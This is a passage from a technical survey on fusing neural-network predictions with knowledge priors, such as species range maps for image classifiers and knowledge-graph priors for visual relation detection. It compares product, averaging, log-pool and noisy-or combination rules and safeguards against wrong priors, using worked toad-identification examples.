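Suppose that 0.9% of all sightings near the pond are spiny toads and 0.1% are European toads. With λ set to 8,142, the number of species, the scores are 0.99 and 0.89. The spiny toad is sighted nine times as often as the European toad, but its score is only 1.1 times as high. Such a prior is good at excluding species that live elsewhere, but it does little to distinguish between species that live in the same area.

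Google's newest range model estimates the share directly. Van Merriënboer, Harrell and colleagues trained it on 2 billion records of 100,000 species (*OCELOT*, 2026). They also drop the assumption that all species are equally common, and divide by each species' overall frequency to avoid double counting. Strictly, that frequency should come from the classifier's training photographs, which may have a different mix of species from the records used for the map.

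*Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* provides the standard test and a range model called SINR. According to Dorm and colleagues, the image classifier alone identifies 75.4% of the test photographs correctly, and adding SINR raises this to about 81.5%. Van Merriënboer and colleagues report 86.4% for OCELOT. They changed the data, the network and the training method together, so the contribution of each is unknown.

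One of their experiments separates map quality from prior quality. They varied how much weight training gave to heavily visited places, then scored each model against range maps of 535 North American birds and as a prior:

| Weight on a place during training | Match to bird range maps | Accuracy as a prior |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every place | 80.8 | 86.6 |
| Square root of its number of records | 83.2 | 86.4 |
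| Full number of records | 84.2 | 85.5 |

The order reverses, and a model that follows the volunteers' habits matches the bird maps best, perhaps because the maps also come from volunteers' records.

The photograph test can also understate the value of satellite data, because its photographs come from places that people visit, where past sightings are plentiful. When van Merriënboer and colleagues added satellite data, predictions for regions that they had removed from training improved by 51%, but accuracy on the photographs, with the predictions used as a prior, rose only from 86.2% to 86.4%. The satellite data could matter far more for a camera trap in a remote forest.

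#### Maps with a hard edge

Conservation work often needs maps that show where a species is present and where it is absent. Dorm and colleagues made such maps by applying cut-offs to SINR's scores, then tested them as priors. Such a prior multiplies the classifier's score for any species outside its range by zero, so they also tested a version that multiplies it by a small constant, such as 0.01.

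The first column of figures is the maps' average F1 against expert-drawn ranges for 2,418 species. The others are the accuracy of the combined prediction, in percent:

| Cut-off | Map F1 | Zero outside the range | Small constant outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every species | 40.2 | 52.7 | 75.7 |
| 0.1 for every species | 55.2 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Lowest score at any known sighting | 54.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
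| Score that 95% of known sightings exceed | 60.8 | 80.0 | 81.8 |

SINR's original scores, with no cut-off, gave an accuracy of 81.6%, compared with 75.4% for the image classifier alone. A cut-off of 0.5 lowered accuracy to almost 23 points below the image classifier's. SINR's scores are generally low, so this cut-off marked most species as absent from nearly everywhere, and evidence from a photograph could not reverse that.

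The last two rows show again that a better map can be a worse prior. The cut-off that 95% of sightings exceed produces much better maps because it ignores strays and misidentifications. But with zeros outside the range, it was a slightly worse prior than the looser cut-off, which never excludes a place where the species has been seen. When a constant of 0.01 replaced the zeros, the better map was also the better prior. With this constant, the classifier can outweigh the map if it favours a species outside its range by more than 100:1.

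The best hard-edged map beat SINR's original scores by only 0.2 points, which is too little to justify discarding them. But the result suggests that they contain little useful information beyond a rough division into present and absent.

#### Species that the map doesn't cover

A classifier often covers species that the range model does not. In *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, Zhu, Lange and Hamilton (2025) used a classifier covering 55,300 species and a version of SINR covering 44,800. The other 10,500 species had no prior and needed a substitute.

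The usual approach gave every species missing from SINR the same fixed value. This favoured the missing species, because SINR's scores are always below 1 and mostly far below it. If a missing species gets 1 and a covered one gets 0.05, the missing species has a 20-fold advantage unrelated to where it lives.

Zhu and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.2, and the best, 0.02, improved accuracy by 2.4% over the baseline. They also varied the range model by training it for longer, changing its size and adding a constant of 0.001 to its scores to avoid values near zero. Together, these changes gained only 0.1%. Only 9,800 of the 282,900 test photographs showed a missing species, so much of the improvement presumably came from the other photographs, where missing species had been predicted instead of the right one.

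They conclude that the factors behind a good prior may differ from those behind an accurate range map. Their result also means that wider coverage could account for some of OCELOT's five-point lead over SINR.

A fixed value of 0.02 is a compromise, because the scores of covered species vary from place to place. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the average score at the photograph's location might be better, but they haven't tested it.

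### Location priors with current models

The training data of large text-and-image models presumably includes a good deal about where animals live. If the models could use that information, adding the coordinates to the prompt might replace the range model. *Seeing Is Locating* (Wongso, Muhammad et al., 2026) tested this on six "decision models", language models that return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. Four have public weights, and the other two are OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and a commercial model called Jev.

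The figures are the percentage points that each method added to the accuracy of the four public models:

| Photographs | Coordinates typed into the prompt | Output multiplied by a location prior |
|---|---|---|
| iNat2018 | 5.4 to 7.0 | 25.2 to 26.7 |
| iNat2017 | 5.4 to 7.0 | 12.9 to 14.0 |
| Satellite images of buildings and land use | Almost nothing | 3.8 to 6.0 |
| Everyday photographs (YFCC) | Almost nothing | No improvement |

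The models seem to lack the geographical knowledge, at least in a form they can retrieve from coordinates. Given only the coordinates, the public models picked the right iNat2018 species from lists of 20 species at most 18.5% of the time. The range model alone was right 48.9% of the time.

As that last figure also shows, the decision models were weak at telling species apart, and the prior's gain of more than 25 points made up much of their final accuracy. Even with the prior, none of them reached the 60.2% that an older classifier, trained specifically on these species, got from the image alone. The same prior raised that classifier to 73.5%, so a specialized classifier combined with a location prior is still the better system for identifying species.

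The test was also easier than real use in one respect. The decision models couldn't handle thousands of labels, so Wongso and colleagues gave them the specialized classifier's 20 best guesses for each photograph, which included the right species 92% of the time. The range model learned from the training part of the same data sets, so it shares any bias in where people took the pictures.

Wongso and colleagues also measured how strongly errors cluster in particular regions, which may not show in an average. On iNat2018, the prior cut the public models' clustering scores from 34–54 to about 7. The specialized classifier's score rose from 23.3 to 28.4, even though the prior made it more accurate overall.

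### Priors over the relations between objects

The other objects in a photograph also provide context. If a classifier has found a person and a horse, "person rides horse" is a likely description and "horse wears person" is not. These descriptions have the same form as the triples in a knowledge graph. Choosing between them resembles TaRP's prediction of a relation between two known entities, except that the evidence comes from pixels.

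*Improving Visual Relationship Detection using Semantic Modeling of Scene Descriptions* (Baier, Ma and Tresp, 2018) builds such a prior from 4,000 annotated photographs by counting how often each triple of subject, relation and object occurs. With 100 kinds of object and 70 relations, 700,000 triples are possible, and the resulting three-dimensional table of counts, or tensor, is almost entirely zeros.

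Using the counts directly would rule out every triple that happened not to occur. Baier and colleagues instead trained an embedding model to reproduce the table. From its numbers for the objects and the relation, the model computes an expected count η for every triple. Treating the counts as draws from a Poisson distribution, training minimizes the following sum over all triples, where n is the observed count:

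Σ (η − n × log η)

The expected counts are always above zero, and they are higher for triples that resemble common ones. For example, if people often ride motorcycles in the photographs, riding a bike becomes plausible too. The model can learn that motorcycles and bikes are similar from other triples, such as those recording that both have wheels and handlebars.

The visual side has three stages. A detector proposes regions that may contain objects. One network classifies the object in each region, and a second classifies the relation from the area covering both regions. Writing s, r and o for the subject, relation and object, the final score is

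score = η(s, r, o) × P(s | image) × P(r | image) × P(o | image) / (P(s) × P(r) × P(o))

The denominator holds the training frequencies, so Baier and colleagues remove the training prior before multiplying by the new one. This division can change the answer. Suppose the relation network gives "next to" 0.30 and "rides" 0.05 for a person and a horse, and these relations make up 10% and 1% of the training triples. Dividing each output by its training frequency gives evidence of 3 for "next to" and 5 for "rides". If the expected counts are 8 for "person next to horse" and 20 for "person rides horse", the scores are 24 and 100, so "rides" scores higher. Without the division, the scores would be 2.4 and 1.0, and "next to" would score higher.

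The product assumes that the image region showing a relation depends only on the relation. This is doubtful because the region around a rider and a horse shows both of them. The relation network may already have learned that people ride horses, in which case the prior would count this a second time.

#### Results on familiar and unseen triples

The purest test of the prior is predicate detection, in which the system receives the two objects and has to find the relation between them. The figures are recall, the percentage of the true triples that appear among the 50 highest-ranked for the image. The last column counts only the 1,877 test triples that never occurred in training:

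| Prior | All test triples | Triples never seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| None, images alone | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Earlier system with a prior based on word meanings | 47.9 | 8.5 |
| DistMult | 42.2 | 12.4 |
| Multiway neural network | 51.8 | 16.6 |
| RESCAL | 52.7 | 16.3 |
| ComplEx | 53.1 | 15.7 |

The earlier system, published by Stanford researchers in 2016, used the same visual networks, so the comparison is mostly between priors. The best new prior raised recall from 47.9 to 53.1, while DistMult lowered it to 42.2. DistMult's recall was still about six times that from the images alone, so it helped, but less than the 2016 system's prior did.

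This may be because DistMult multiplies the numbers for the subject, the relation and the object and adds up the products, so swapping subject and object never changes the result. "Person rides horse" and "horse rides person" get the same expected count, which is a clear handicap in this task. ComplEx, which came first of the four, extends DistMult with complex numbers that let it distinguish the two directions. Baier and colleagues don't test this explanation.

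Recall was much lower when the system also had to find and outline the objects. Among the top 100 triples, it was 1.9% for images alone, 14.7% for the earlier system and 17.1% with ComplEx. A prior over triples can do little to make up for objects that the detector misses.

On unseen triples, all four new priors, even DistMult, beat the earlier system, and the multiway network nearly doubled the earlier system's recall. A prior can therefore be worse on familiar combinations and better on new ones, and an average over both would mostly reflect the familiar ones. Recall is still low, with five in six unseen relations missing from the top 50. These priors also come from counts in a single photograph collection, so they inherit its biases.

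As the lists of numbers grew longer, the performance of ComplEx and RESCAL on the full test set levelled off. On unseen triples, performance peaked at about 8 numbers for ComplEx, 10 for the multiway network and 14 for RESCAL, and then declined. With more numbers, a model can reproduce the table's zeros more exactly, including those for triples that are plausible but didn't appear in 4,000 photographs.

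## Choosing the rule that combines the two predictions

Near-zero values in a prior have a large effect in these image systems because the systems multiply the two predictions. Other rules treat small probabilities differently, so the same network and prior can give different answers depending on the rule.

### Five rules and what each assumes

Here n is the network's probability of an answer, k is the knowledge source's probability of that answer, and t is the answer's share of the training set. Each rule gives every answer a score, and dividing the scores by their total turns them into probabilities.

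| Rule | Score | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Product | n × k / t | The sources are conditionally independent |
| Average | w × n + (1 − w) × k | Each case comes from one of two populations, one described by n and the other by k |
| Weighted log pool | nᵃ × kᵇ / tᶜ | The sources overlap, or are miscalibrated, to a constant degree |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − n) × (1 − k) | Either source can establish an answer without the other |
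| Trained combiner | A function of n and k, fitted to labelled cases | New cases resemble the labelled ones |

The product is Bayes' rule with the training prior divided out. It also needs n and k to be accurate probabilities.

The average, or linear pool, suits a case such as a box of records from two surveys, where n describes the animals in one survey and k those in the other. The right probability for a record of unknown origin is then the average weighted by each survey's share of the box. *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012) points out that this is generally not the situation when several sources give partial information about the same object, as a photograph and a range map do about one toad. The average also weakens good evidence when the other source adds no information. At a pond where both toads are equally common, the product leaves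 the network's 0.7 unchanged, but an equally weighted average lowers it to 0.6.

The weighted log pool is a log n + b log k − c log t, where n is the network's prediction, k is the knowledge source's prediction and t is the training frequencies. Setting all three weights to 1 gives the product rule, nk/t. A weight below 1 flattens a prediction, which is useful when its source is overconfident or repeats part of the other's information. Temperature scaling does the same to the network's prediction, with a = 1/T. Allard and colleagues set c = a + b − 1, so that if both sources return the training frequencies, the pool does too. Speech engineers tune the weights for the external and internal language models separately.

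Noisy-or comes from models of causes and effects, in which any of several infections might produce a fever. It assumes that each cause can produce the effect by itself and that the others don't interfere. *UNO* (Tian, Cheung and colleagues, 2019) argues that separate image networks meet this condition because each can label a scene on its own. The rule suits a prior poorly, because much of the purpose of a range map is to rule species out. If the map gives a species zero, the score is still n, so the map can count against that species only by supporting its rivals.

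A trained combiner can be anything from a logistic regression to a small neural network. A logistic regression that takes log n and log k as inputs, with the same weights for every answer, is a weighted log pool with powers learned from the data.

### How a small error becomes a veto

Suppose a photograph could show a European toad, a spiny toad or a natterjack. A network trained on equal numbers of each gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The range map gives 0.001, 0.50 and 0.499, because volunteers have hardly ever reported European toads nearby.

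With balanced training, t is the same for all three species and cancels. The products are 0.0009, 0.045 and 0.00499. Dividing by their total gives 0.02, 0.88 and 0.10, so the spiny toad is the most probable species. The equal average gives 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, which makes the European toad the most probable instead.

If European toads make up one in a thousand of the toads there, the product is right, and the average gives too little weight to decisive knowledge. But if few volunteers visit the area and the correct prior is 0.05 for the European toad and 0.475 for each of the others, the product narrowly picks the European toad, by 0.49 to 0.46. In that case, an error of less than five percentage points in the map was enough to make the product reject the species to which the network gave a 90% probability.

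The table shows the winner under each prior. The log pool here raises the network's prediction to the power of 1 and the map's to the power of 0.25.

| Rule | Prior of 0.001 for the European toad | Prior of 0.05 for the European toad |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Spiny, 0.88 | European, 0.49 |
| Average | European, 0.45 | European, 0.48 |
| Weighted log pool | European, 0.66 | European, 0.84 |
| Noisy-or | European, 0.46 | European, 0.47 |

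The average and noisy-or hardly react to the change because they depend on the difference between 0.001 and 0.05, which is only 0.049. The product depends on the ratio, which is 50. The log pool reacts more than the average and noisy-or but less than the product. With the wrong map, the log pool picks the European toad for any power below about 0.37.

This disagreement about the winner can arise only when there are at least three possible answers. *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* (Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel, 2001) proved that with two classes and two classifiers, the arithmetic and geometric means always give the same decision. The product ranks answers in the same order as the geometric mean, so it gives that decision too. If the two sources give one answer probabilities p and q, the product favours it when pq is greater than (1 − p)(1 − q), which happens exactly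 when the average of p and q is more than a half. In the first toad example, the network's 0.7 and the map's 0.1 average 0.40 and combine to 0.21 under the product, so the spiny toad wins under both rules and only the confidence differs.

A probability of exactly zero is worse than a small one. If one source gives an answer 0 and the other gives it 1, every product is zero and the answers can't be ranked. Allard and colleagues suggest keeping all probabilities within a range such as 0.001 to 0.999. This keeps the products above zero, but it wouldn't have helped the European toad, whose prior was already 0.001.

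### Why averaging tolerates estimation errors

*On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) gives the standard explanation. It derives both the product and the average from Bayes' rule, but the average requires stronger assumptions.

Write n = t(1 + d) and k = t(1 + e), so that d and e are the proportions by which the two sources change the baseline t. The product's score is then

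n × k / t = t(1 + d)(1 + e) = t(1 + d + e + de)

If d and e are both small, de is negligible, and the remaining terms equal n + k − t. When t is the same for every answer, this ranks the answers in the same order as the average. The average therefore approximates the product when the sources are independent and neither source's prediction is far from the baseline.

That second condition rarely holds for a useful classifier. For the European toad, t is 1/3, d is 1.7 and e is −0.997. The exact score is 0.008 times the baseline, but the approximation is 1.7 times.

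The average should therefore have done worse, but in Kittler and colleagues' experiments it did better. They trained four classifiers on 18,468 handwritten digits from American envelopes and tested combinations of them on another 2,213:

| Method | Digits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 94.8% |
| Product | 84.7% |
| Highest probability from any classifier | 93.9% |
| Majority vote | 98.0% |
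| Average | 98.1% |
| Median | 98.2% |

The product did worse than each of the four classifiers. For one handwritten 0, three classifiers assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 1.00 to the correct digit, and the fourth assigned it 0.00. The average of these is 0.74, but the product is zero.

Kittler and colleagues explain the result by how each rule passes on errors. Suppose each source's estimate is its true probability plus an error. To a first approximation, the errors multiply an answer's score by

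- 1 + the sum of (error / true probability), under the product
- 1 + (sum of errors) / (sum of true probabilities), under the average

The product divides each error by its own probability, so it greatly magnifies errors in small probabilities. The average divides the total error by the total probability, which for the leading answer is often above 1. In the toad example, the map's error of −0.049 shrinks the European toad's score to 1 − 0.049/0.05 = 0.02 of its correct value under the product, but only to 1 − 0.049/0.95 ≈ 0.95 under the average.

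The digit experiment probably exaggerates the product's weakness. One of the four classifiers returned zero for all ten digits whenever a character matched none of its stored patterns. Those zeros meant it had no information, but multiplying by them rules out every digit. Returning 0.1 for every digit would have left the decision to the other three classifiers. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition by Combined Classifiers*, van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998) found that the product was among the best rules on another set of digits, and the best for combining linear classifiers.

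Kittler and colleagues' other experiment verified people's identity from a frontal face image, a profile and a voice recording. With the acceptance threshold set so that false acceptances and false rejections were equally common, voice alone had an error rate of 1.4%. Averaging the predictions halved that to 0.7%, but multiplying them left it at 1.4%. The measurements from different sources were only weakly correlated, so dependence between them was probably not the main problem. But the test had only 37 people, too few for such a small difference to mean much.

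Allard and colleagues found the opposite order when they simulated rock structures and combined probabilities from several observations of each site. The weighted log pool predicted best and the average worst. Averaging therefore protects against bad probabilities but reduces accuracy when the probabilities are good.

### What the theory of pooling opinions adds

Statisticians had long studied how to merge the probabilities of several experts, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed the results. In much of this work, statisticians start with a property that a good rule should have, then work out which rules have it.

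One such property concerns new evidence. Suppose two doctors put the probability that a patient has a disease at 0.5 and 0.1. Both then read the same test result, which is nine times as probable if the patient has the disease. They could pool their opinions and then update the pooled probability, or they could each update and then pool:

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
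| Average | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Geometric average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Updating on a test result before or after combining the predictions should give the same answer, and only the geometric average meets this requirement. It is a weighted log pool in which the sources' powers add up to 1, here a half each. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, no other kind of rule has this property. The product fails because updating both predictions before multiplying them counts the same test result twice.

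In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) explain why the geometric average still isn't always the best rule. The requirement makes sense when the experts share all their information. If each doctor had run a separate test, the group would have two pieces of evidence and should count both. For private information, Dietrich and List propose instead that the pooled result should be the same whether one person learns something before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. They prove that only multiplicative rules satisfy this requirement.

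They illustrate the difference with a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9. If the experts all rely on the same data, the combined probability should be 0.9. If each has separate evidence that raised the probability from a much lower starting point, it should be higher. With two such experts and an even starting point, multiplying their odds gives 81:1, a probability of about 0.99. Averaging would still give 0.9, because an average cannot exceed the highest probability being averaged.

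Dietrich and List defend the ordinary average as a procedure that can represent each person's opinion fairly, but not as the best use of evidence. Late fusion doesn't need to be fair to a range map, so this defence doesn't apply to it. Evans and Guo (2022), however, prefer the average in *Combining Evidence* because it preserves a consensus about what the evidence supports, which they find other rules don't.

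Most of the information behind a network's prediction and a prior is private in Dietrich and List's sense, because the network uses pixels and the prior uses sightings or facts. Both also reflect class frequencies, but dividing by t already corrects for that. The corrected product is therefore a sensible starting point, to be adjusted for any other information the two sources share.

### When the sources overlap

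Allard and colleagues, who extend earlier reviews by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, describe the extreme case in which every source relies on the same observation. The sources then all return the same probability, which is already the right answer.

Partial overlap is more common. Suppose the training set is balanced, and the network and the map each favour the spiny toad by 9:1. In each case, a factor of 3 comes from the dry habitat, which is visible in the photograph and also shaped the map. The other factor of 3 is the source's own. The correct odds count the habitat once:

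3 × 3 × 3 = 27, a probability of 0.964

Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 9 = 81, a probability of 0.988. This implies a 1.2% chance of error, but the real chance is 3.6%, about three times as high. Someone who automatically accepts identifications above 0.98 would accept this one, even though its real probability is only 0.964.

Overlap can also change which species is favoured. Suppose the network still favours the spiny toad by 9:1, but the map's own information, excluding habitat, favours the European toad by 15:1. The habitat favours the spiny toad by 3:1, so the map as a whole favours the European toad by 5:1. Multiplying the network's odds by the map's favours the spiny toad by 9:5, but counting the habitat only once favours the European toad by 15:9.

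A weighted log pool can correct the first example exactly, because raising both 9s to the power 0.75 gives a product of 27. Independent sources need powers of 1, and identical sources need powers that add up to 1. Fixed powers are a compromise when the overlap varies. For example, a photo of a toad on a plain white tray gives no clue to the habitat, so the photo's evidence should count in full. In the exact version of Allard and colleagues' formula, the powers depend on the answer and on the particular data, while the practical version uses one constant per source.

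### Two experiments on visual question answering

The rules so far assume that both sources score the same list of answers. Systems that answer questions about photographs can produce such lists from very different kinds of knowledge. OK-VQA, a common benchmark, contains questions that need facts from outside the picture, such as how old you have to be in Canada to drink the wine shown.

*KRISP* (Marino, Chen and colleagues, 2020) combines two models that each score possible answers. One is a transformer, initialized from the language model BERT, that takes the question and image features as input. The other uses a knowledge graph of about 8,000 concepts, assembled from DBpedia and three other sources. It starts from the concepts in the question and the objects that image classifiers detect, passes information along the graph's links, and scores concepts as possible answers. KRISP's final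 answer is the one with the highest score from either model.

That rule is simple, but it needs the two answerers' scores to be on the same scale. Otherwise, an overconfident answerer would win most disagreements. The rule also ignores agreement, so an answer that both score at 0.6 loses to one that a single answerer scores at 0.7.

| Version | Accuracy on OK-VQA (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer trained alone | 29.3 |
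| KRISP with random links in the graph | 30.2 |
| Graph features fed into the transformer, one list of answers | 31.0 |
| KRISP, graph's answers only | 29.4 |
| KRISP, transformer's answers only | 31.5 |
| KRISP, highest score from either | 32.3 |
| Perfect choice between the two answerers | 36.7 |

KRISP beat the transformer trained alone by 3.0 points, but combining the two parts' finished answers accounts for only 0.8 of them. The other 2.2 came from training the parts together, which improved the transformer's own answers. KRISP still gained 0.9 points when the graph's links were random, so part of the improvement came from the added model components and not from the facts in the graph.

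Marino and colleagues also list a version with "no late fusion", which scored 31.1%. The name is misleading because that version still picks the highest score from either list. The only change is that the graph scores answers without the transformer's internal features.

The two answerers got different questions right, so a perfect choice between them would have added 4.4 points to KRISP's score. A better rule than taking the highest-scoring answer could therefore have helped. KRISP also gave 780 different correct answers, compared with 719 for the transformer alone, which suggests that the graph helped with rarer answers. KRISP's advantage shrank as the transformer improved. After the transformer was trained further on another set of questions about images, the gap was 0.7 points, or 1.8 when the graph network had that training as well.

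A study from October 2026 asked how deep in a network outside knowledge should enter. Saha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-Guided Visual Question Answering*, had Llama 3.3 70B read each OK-VQA question with an automatic caption of the photograph. For each one, the language model listed what to look for, what to ignore and which facts were needed. An encoder turned the first and last of these lists into a single vector of numbers. Saha and colleagues then compared three versions of a smaller system, in which an image network passes a summary of the photograph to a text model that writes the answer:

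| Use of the guidance | Exact answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4 |
| Merged with the image summary just before the text model | 39.4 |
| Injected into the last six layers of the image network | 31.8 |

The shallow version did better overall than deep injection, but deep injection was the best of the three on "where" questions. On "who" questions, deep injection lowered accuracy from 25.4% with no guidance to 10.0%, and on yes/no questions, from 65.2% to 45.6%. Saha and colleagues suggest that one vector applied to every part of the image can't indicate which region each concept refers to.

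They call the shallow version decision-level late fusion, but it merges internal features before the system produces any answer. By the definitions used here, all of their guided systems are feature-level, so the result doesn't compare multiplying or averaging the two predictions with deeper integration. KRISP comes closer to that comparison. In its experiments, producing separate answers beat feeding the graph into the transformer by only 1.3 points.

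The amount of labelled data may also explain the result. Saha and colleagues started with 3,144 questions, about six per answer, and had Llama paraphrase them into roughly 36,000. The paraphrases added new wording but no new photographs or answers. The deep version also had to retrain half of the image network's layers, while the shallow one left it unchanged. With more data, the deep version might catch up, but Saha and colleagues tested only one amount. They also measured accuracy on their own held-out questions, limited to the 500 most frequent answers, so their percentages aren't comparable with KRISP's.

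### Matching the rule to the situation

The main limit on the choice is the number of labelled cases that have both a network output and a prior. If there are none, the realistic options are the corrected product and the equal average. Calibrating the network first is still possible, because it requires only labelled photographs, even without locations.

If some such cases are available, a weighted log pool is a good next step because it has only two or three powers to fit. Allard and colleagues proved that if a log pool is calibrated, its powers must be the ones that make the observed answers most probable. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, is therefore the natural way to find them. The cases should be new to both sources. Otherwise the fit will favour whichever source has memorized more of them, as may have happened when Cui and Ji trained their face combiner on the image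 network's own training images.

A more flexible combiner needs more data, and the data must cover the conditions of use. Tian and colleagues tested this in a simulator, where a colour camera and a depth sensor each fed a network that labelled every pixel. SSMA, a system that learns to merge the two inputs inside the network, trained on clear and moderately foggy scenes. The product and noisy-or combined the finished outputs of the two separate networks without any training of their own. The figures measure how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, in percent:

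| Conditions | Product | Noisy-or | SSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.3 | 82.6 | 87.4 |
| Moderate fog | 81.2 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Colour camera blacked out | 61.8 | 70.8 | 33.0 |
| Average of all twelve conditions | 68.3 | 71.8 | 62.5 |

Learned fusion performed best in the conditions it was trained on but very poorly when the camera failed. Noisy-or did better than the product during the camera failure, presumably because a confident wrong output from the camera's network couldn't cancel out the depth sensor's. Noisy-or can't account for evidence against an answer, but this mattered less here than it would with a range map because both sources were sensors. Tian and colleagues' full method also adjusts each sensor's weight according to the quality of its input.

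If the rule multiplies the two predictions, the prior's calibration matters most at low probabilities. An answer with an accurate prior of 0.001 should be correct about once in a thousand cases, so checking that value takes several thousand cases. Few knowledge sources come with that much evidence for every answer. If the small values can't be checked, raising the prior to a power below 1 before multiplying is safer than using the plain product, and it still lets the prior count against an answer. If a source returns only yes or no, or returns zeros when it has no information, an average or a vote is safer still.

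Shared information is harder to detect than miscalibration because each source can be perfectly calibrated while their product is overconfident. Detecting it requires checking the calibration of the combined output too. If answers with a combined probability of 0.99 are right only 96% of the time, even though each source is well calibrated, shared information is the likely cause, and lower powers should help.

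Planning to replace the prior is a reason to choose the product, because the map can then be swapped without changing anything else. In a log pool, the exponent on the map depends on how reliable the old map was and how much it overlapped with the photographs, so a new map needs a new fit. A flexible combiner may have learned to correct the old map's mistakes for each species, and would keep applying those corrections even where the new map is right.

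## Limiting the harm of a wrong prior

Multiplication magnifies small errors in a prior, so a system that uses one needs some protection. The amount of protection it needs depends on how wrong the prior can be before it does more harm than good. For a single unknown number, that limit has an exact formula.

### When a wrong prior still helps

Suppose a biologist wants to know the average length of the toads at a pond and measures n of them. Individual toads vary around the true average with variance σ², so the measured average has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The biologist also has a normal prior from earlier studies, with variance τ² and a mean that differs from the true average by δ.

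Bayes' rule gives a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × measured average + (1 − w) × guess, where w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The wrong guess shifts the estimate by (1 − w)δ, and the noise in the measurements adds a variance of w²σ²/n. The mean squared error is therefore

(1 − w)²δ² + w²σ²/n

The prior helps if this is no larger than σ²/n. Subtracting w²σ²/n from both sides and dividing by 1 − w leaves (1 − w)δ² ≤ (1 + w)σ²/n. Substituting the formula for w simplifies this to

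n(δ² − 2τ²) ≤ σ²

If δ² is at most 2τ², the left side is never positive, so the prior helps at every sample size. Otherwise, it helps only up to n = σ²/(δ² − 2τ²). *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (Zou and Liu, 2026) applies the same formula to regression, where it holds for each coefficient separately if the features are uncorrelated.

Take σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.1. The guess can then be wrong by up to 0.45, about 1.4 of the prior's standard deviations, without ever doing harm. If it is wrong by 0.5, the limit is 1/(0.25 − 0.2) = 20 observations. If it is wrong by 1, the limit is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, so the prior helps only with a single observation. The table shows the mean squared error:

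| Observations | No prior | Guess exactly right | Guess wrong by 0.5 | Guess wrong by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.215 | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.022 | 0.133 | 0.467 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.133 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0083 | 0.0103 | 0.0165 |

The guess that is wrong by 0.5 does little damage beyond 20 observations. The guess that is wrong by 1 does the most damage, relative to having no prior, at around ten observations, because a tiny sample is unreliable even without a prior and a large one outweighs the prior.

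The simplest protection is a wider prior. With τ² = 0.5, even a guess that is wrong by 1 never does harm. But if the guess is right, the error at five observations is 0.102 instead of 0.022.

A prior can easily improve on having no prior. Zou and Liu show that a prior centred on a guess does better than an equally wide prior centred on zero only if the guess is closer to the truth than zero is.

We can't rely on more data to correct errors in a range map used as a prior. Each toad has to be identified separately, usually from one photograph, so an error in the map harms the thousandth identification as much as the first.

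### Tempering, floors and mixtures

Three common safeguards change the prior before the multiplication. The three-toad example from the previous section illustrates each one. The network gave the European toad, the spiny toad and the natterjack probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the map gave them 0.001, 0.50 and 0.499.

Tempering gives the map a power below one, as in the weighted log pool. A practical way to choose the power uses held-back validation cases:

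1. Combine the two predictions on every validation case, using powers of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each power, average the logarithm of the probability that the combination gives to the correct answer.
3. Keep the power with the highest average.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily, whereas accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If the best power is 0, the prior isn't worth using. Tempering has the drawback of applying the same discount everywhere. A power of 0.5 turns odds of 9:1 into 3:1 even where the map is right, and a power chosen in well-surveyed regions will be too high for remote ones.

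A floor raises every probability below some minimum to that minimum, then rescales the list. It leaves ordinary odds such as 9:1 alone and matters only for answers that the prior nearly rules out. The small constant that made the hard-edged range maps usable worked in much the same way. Floors add up, however, so a longer list needs a lower minimum. With 8,142 species, a floor of 0.001 gives the species that the map rules out a total of about 8 before rescaling, compared with 1 for the map's own probabilities. If a photograph is too blurred to favour any species, those species would share almost 90% of the posterior.

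A robust mixture blends the knowledge prior with a vague one. Suppose the knowledge prior gets 90% of the weight and a uniform prior gets 10%. The European toad's prior becomes 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.034, and the other two become 0.483 and 0.482. Multiplying by the network's output and rescaling gives posteriors of 0.39, 0.55 and 0.06. The spiny toad still comes first, but its posterior has dropped from 0.88 to 0.55.

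This drop is large for a 10% share because the conflict itself lowers the weight on knowledge. Bayes' rule updates that weight according to how well each part of the mixture predicted the photograph. With balanced training, multiplying each part's probabilities by the network's and adding them up gives

- knowledge: 0.001 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.09 + 0.499 × 0.01 = 0.051
- uniform: (0.90 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.333

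Multiplying these by the starting weights gives 0.0458 and 0.0333, so the weight on knowledge falls from 90% to 0.0458 / 0.0791 = 58%. The posterior is 58% of the plain product's answer plus 42% of the network's. For the spiny toad, this gives 0.58 × 0.88 + 0.42 × 0.09 ≈ 0.55.

If the network had returned 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the weight on knowledge would have fallen to 14% and the European toad's posterior would have been 0.88, compared with 0.17 under the plain product. If the network had instead agreed with the map, giving the spiny toad 0.90 and the European toad 0.01, the weight on knowledge would have risen to 93%, and the spiny toad's posterior would have been 0.91 with or without the uniform part.

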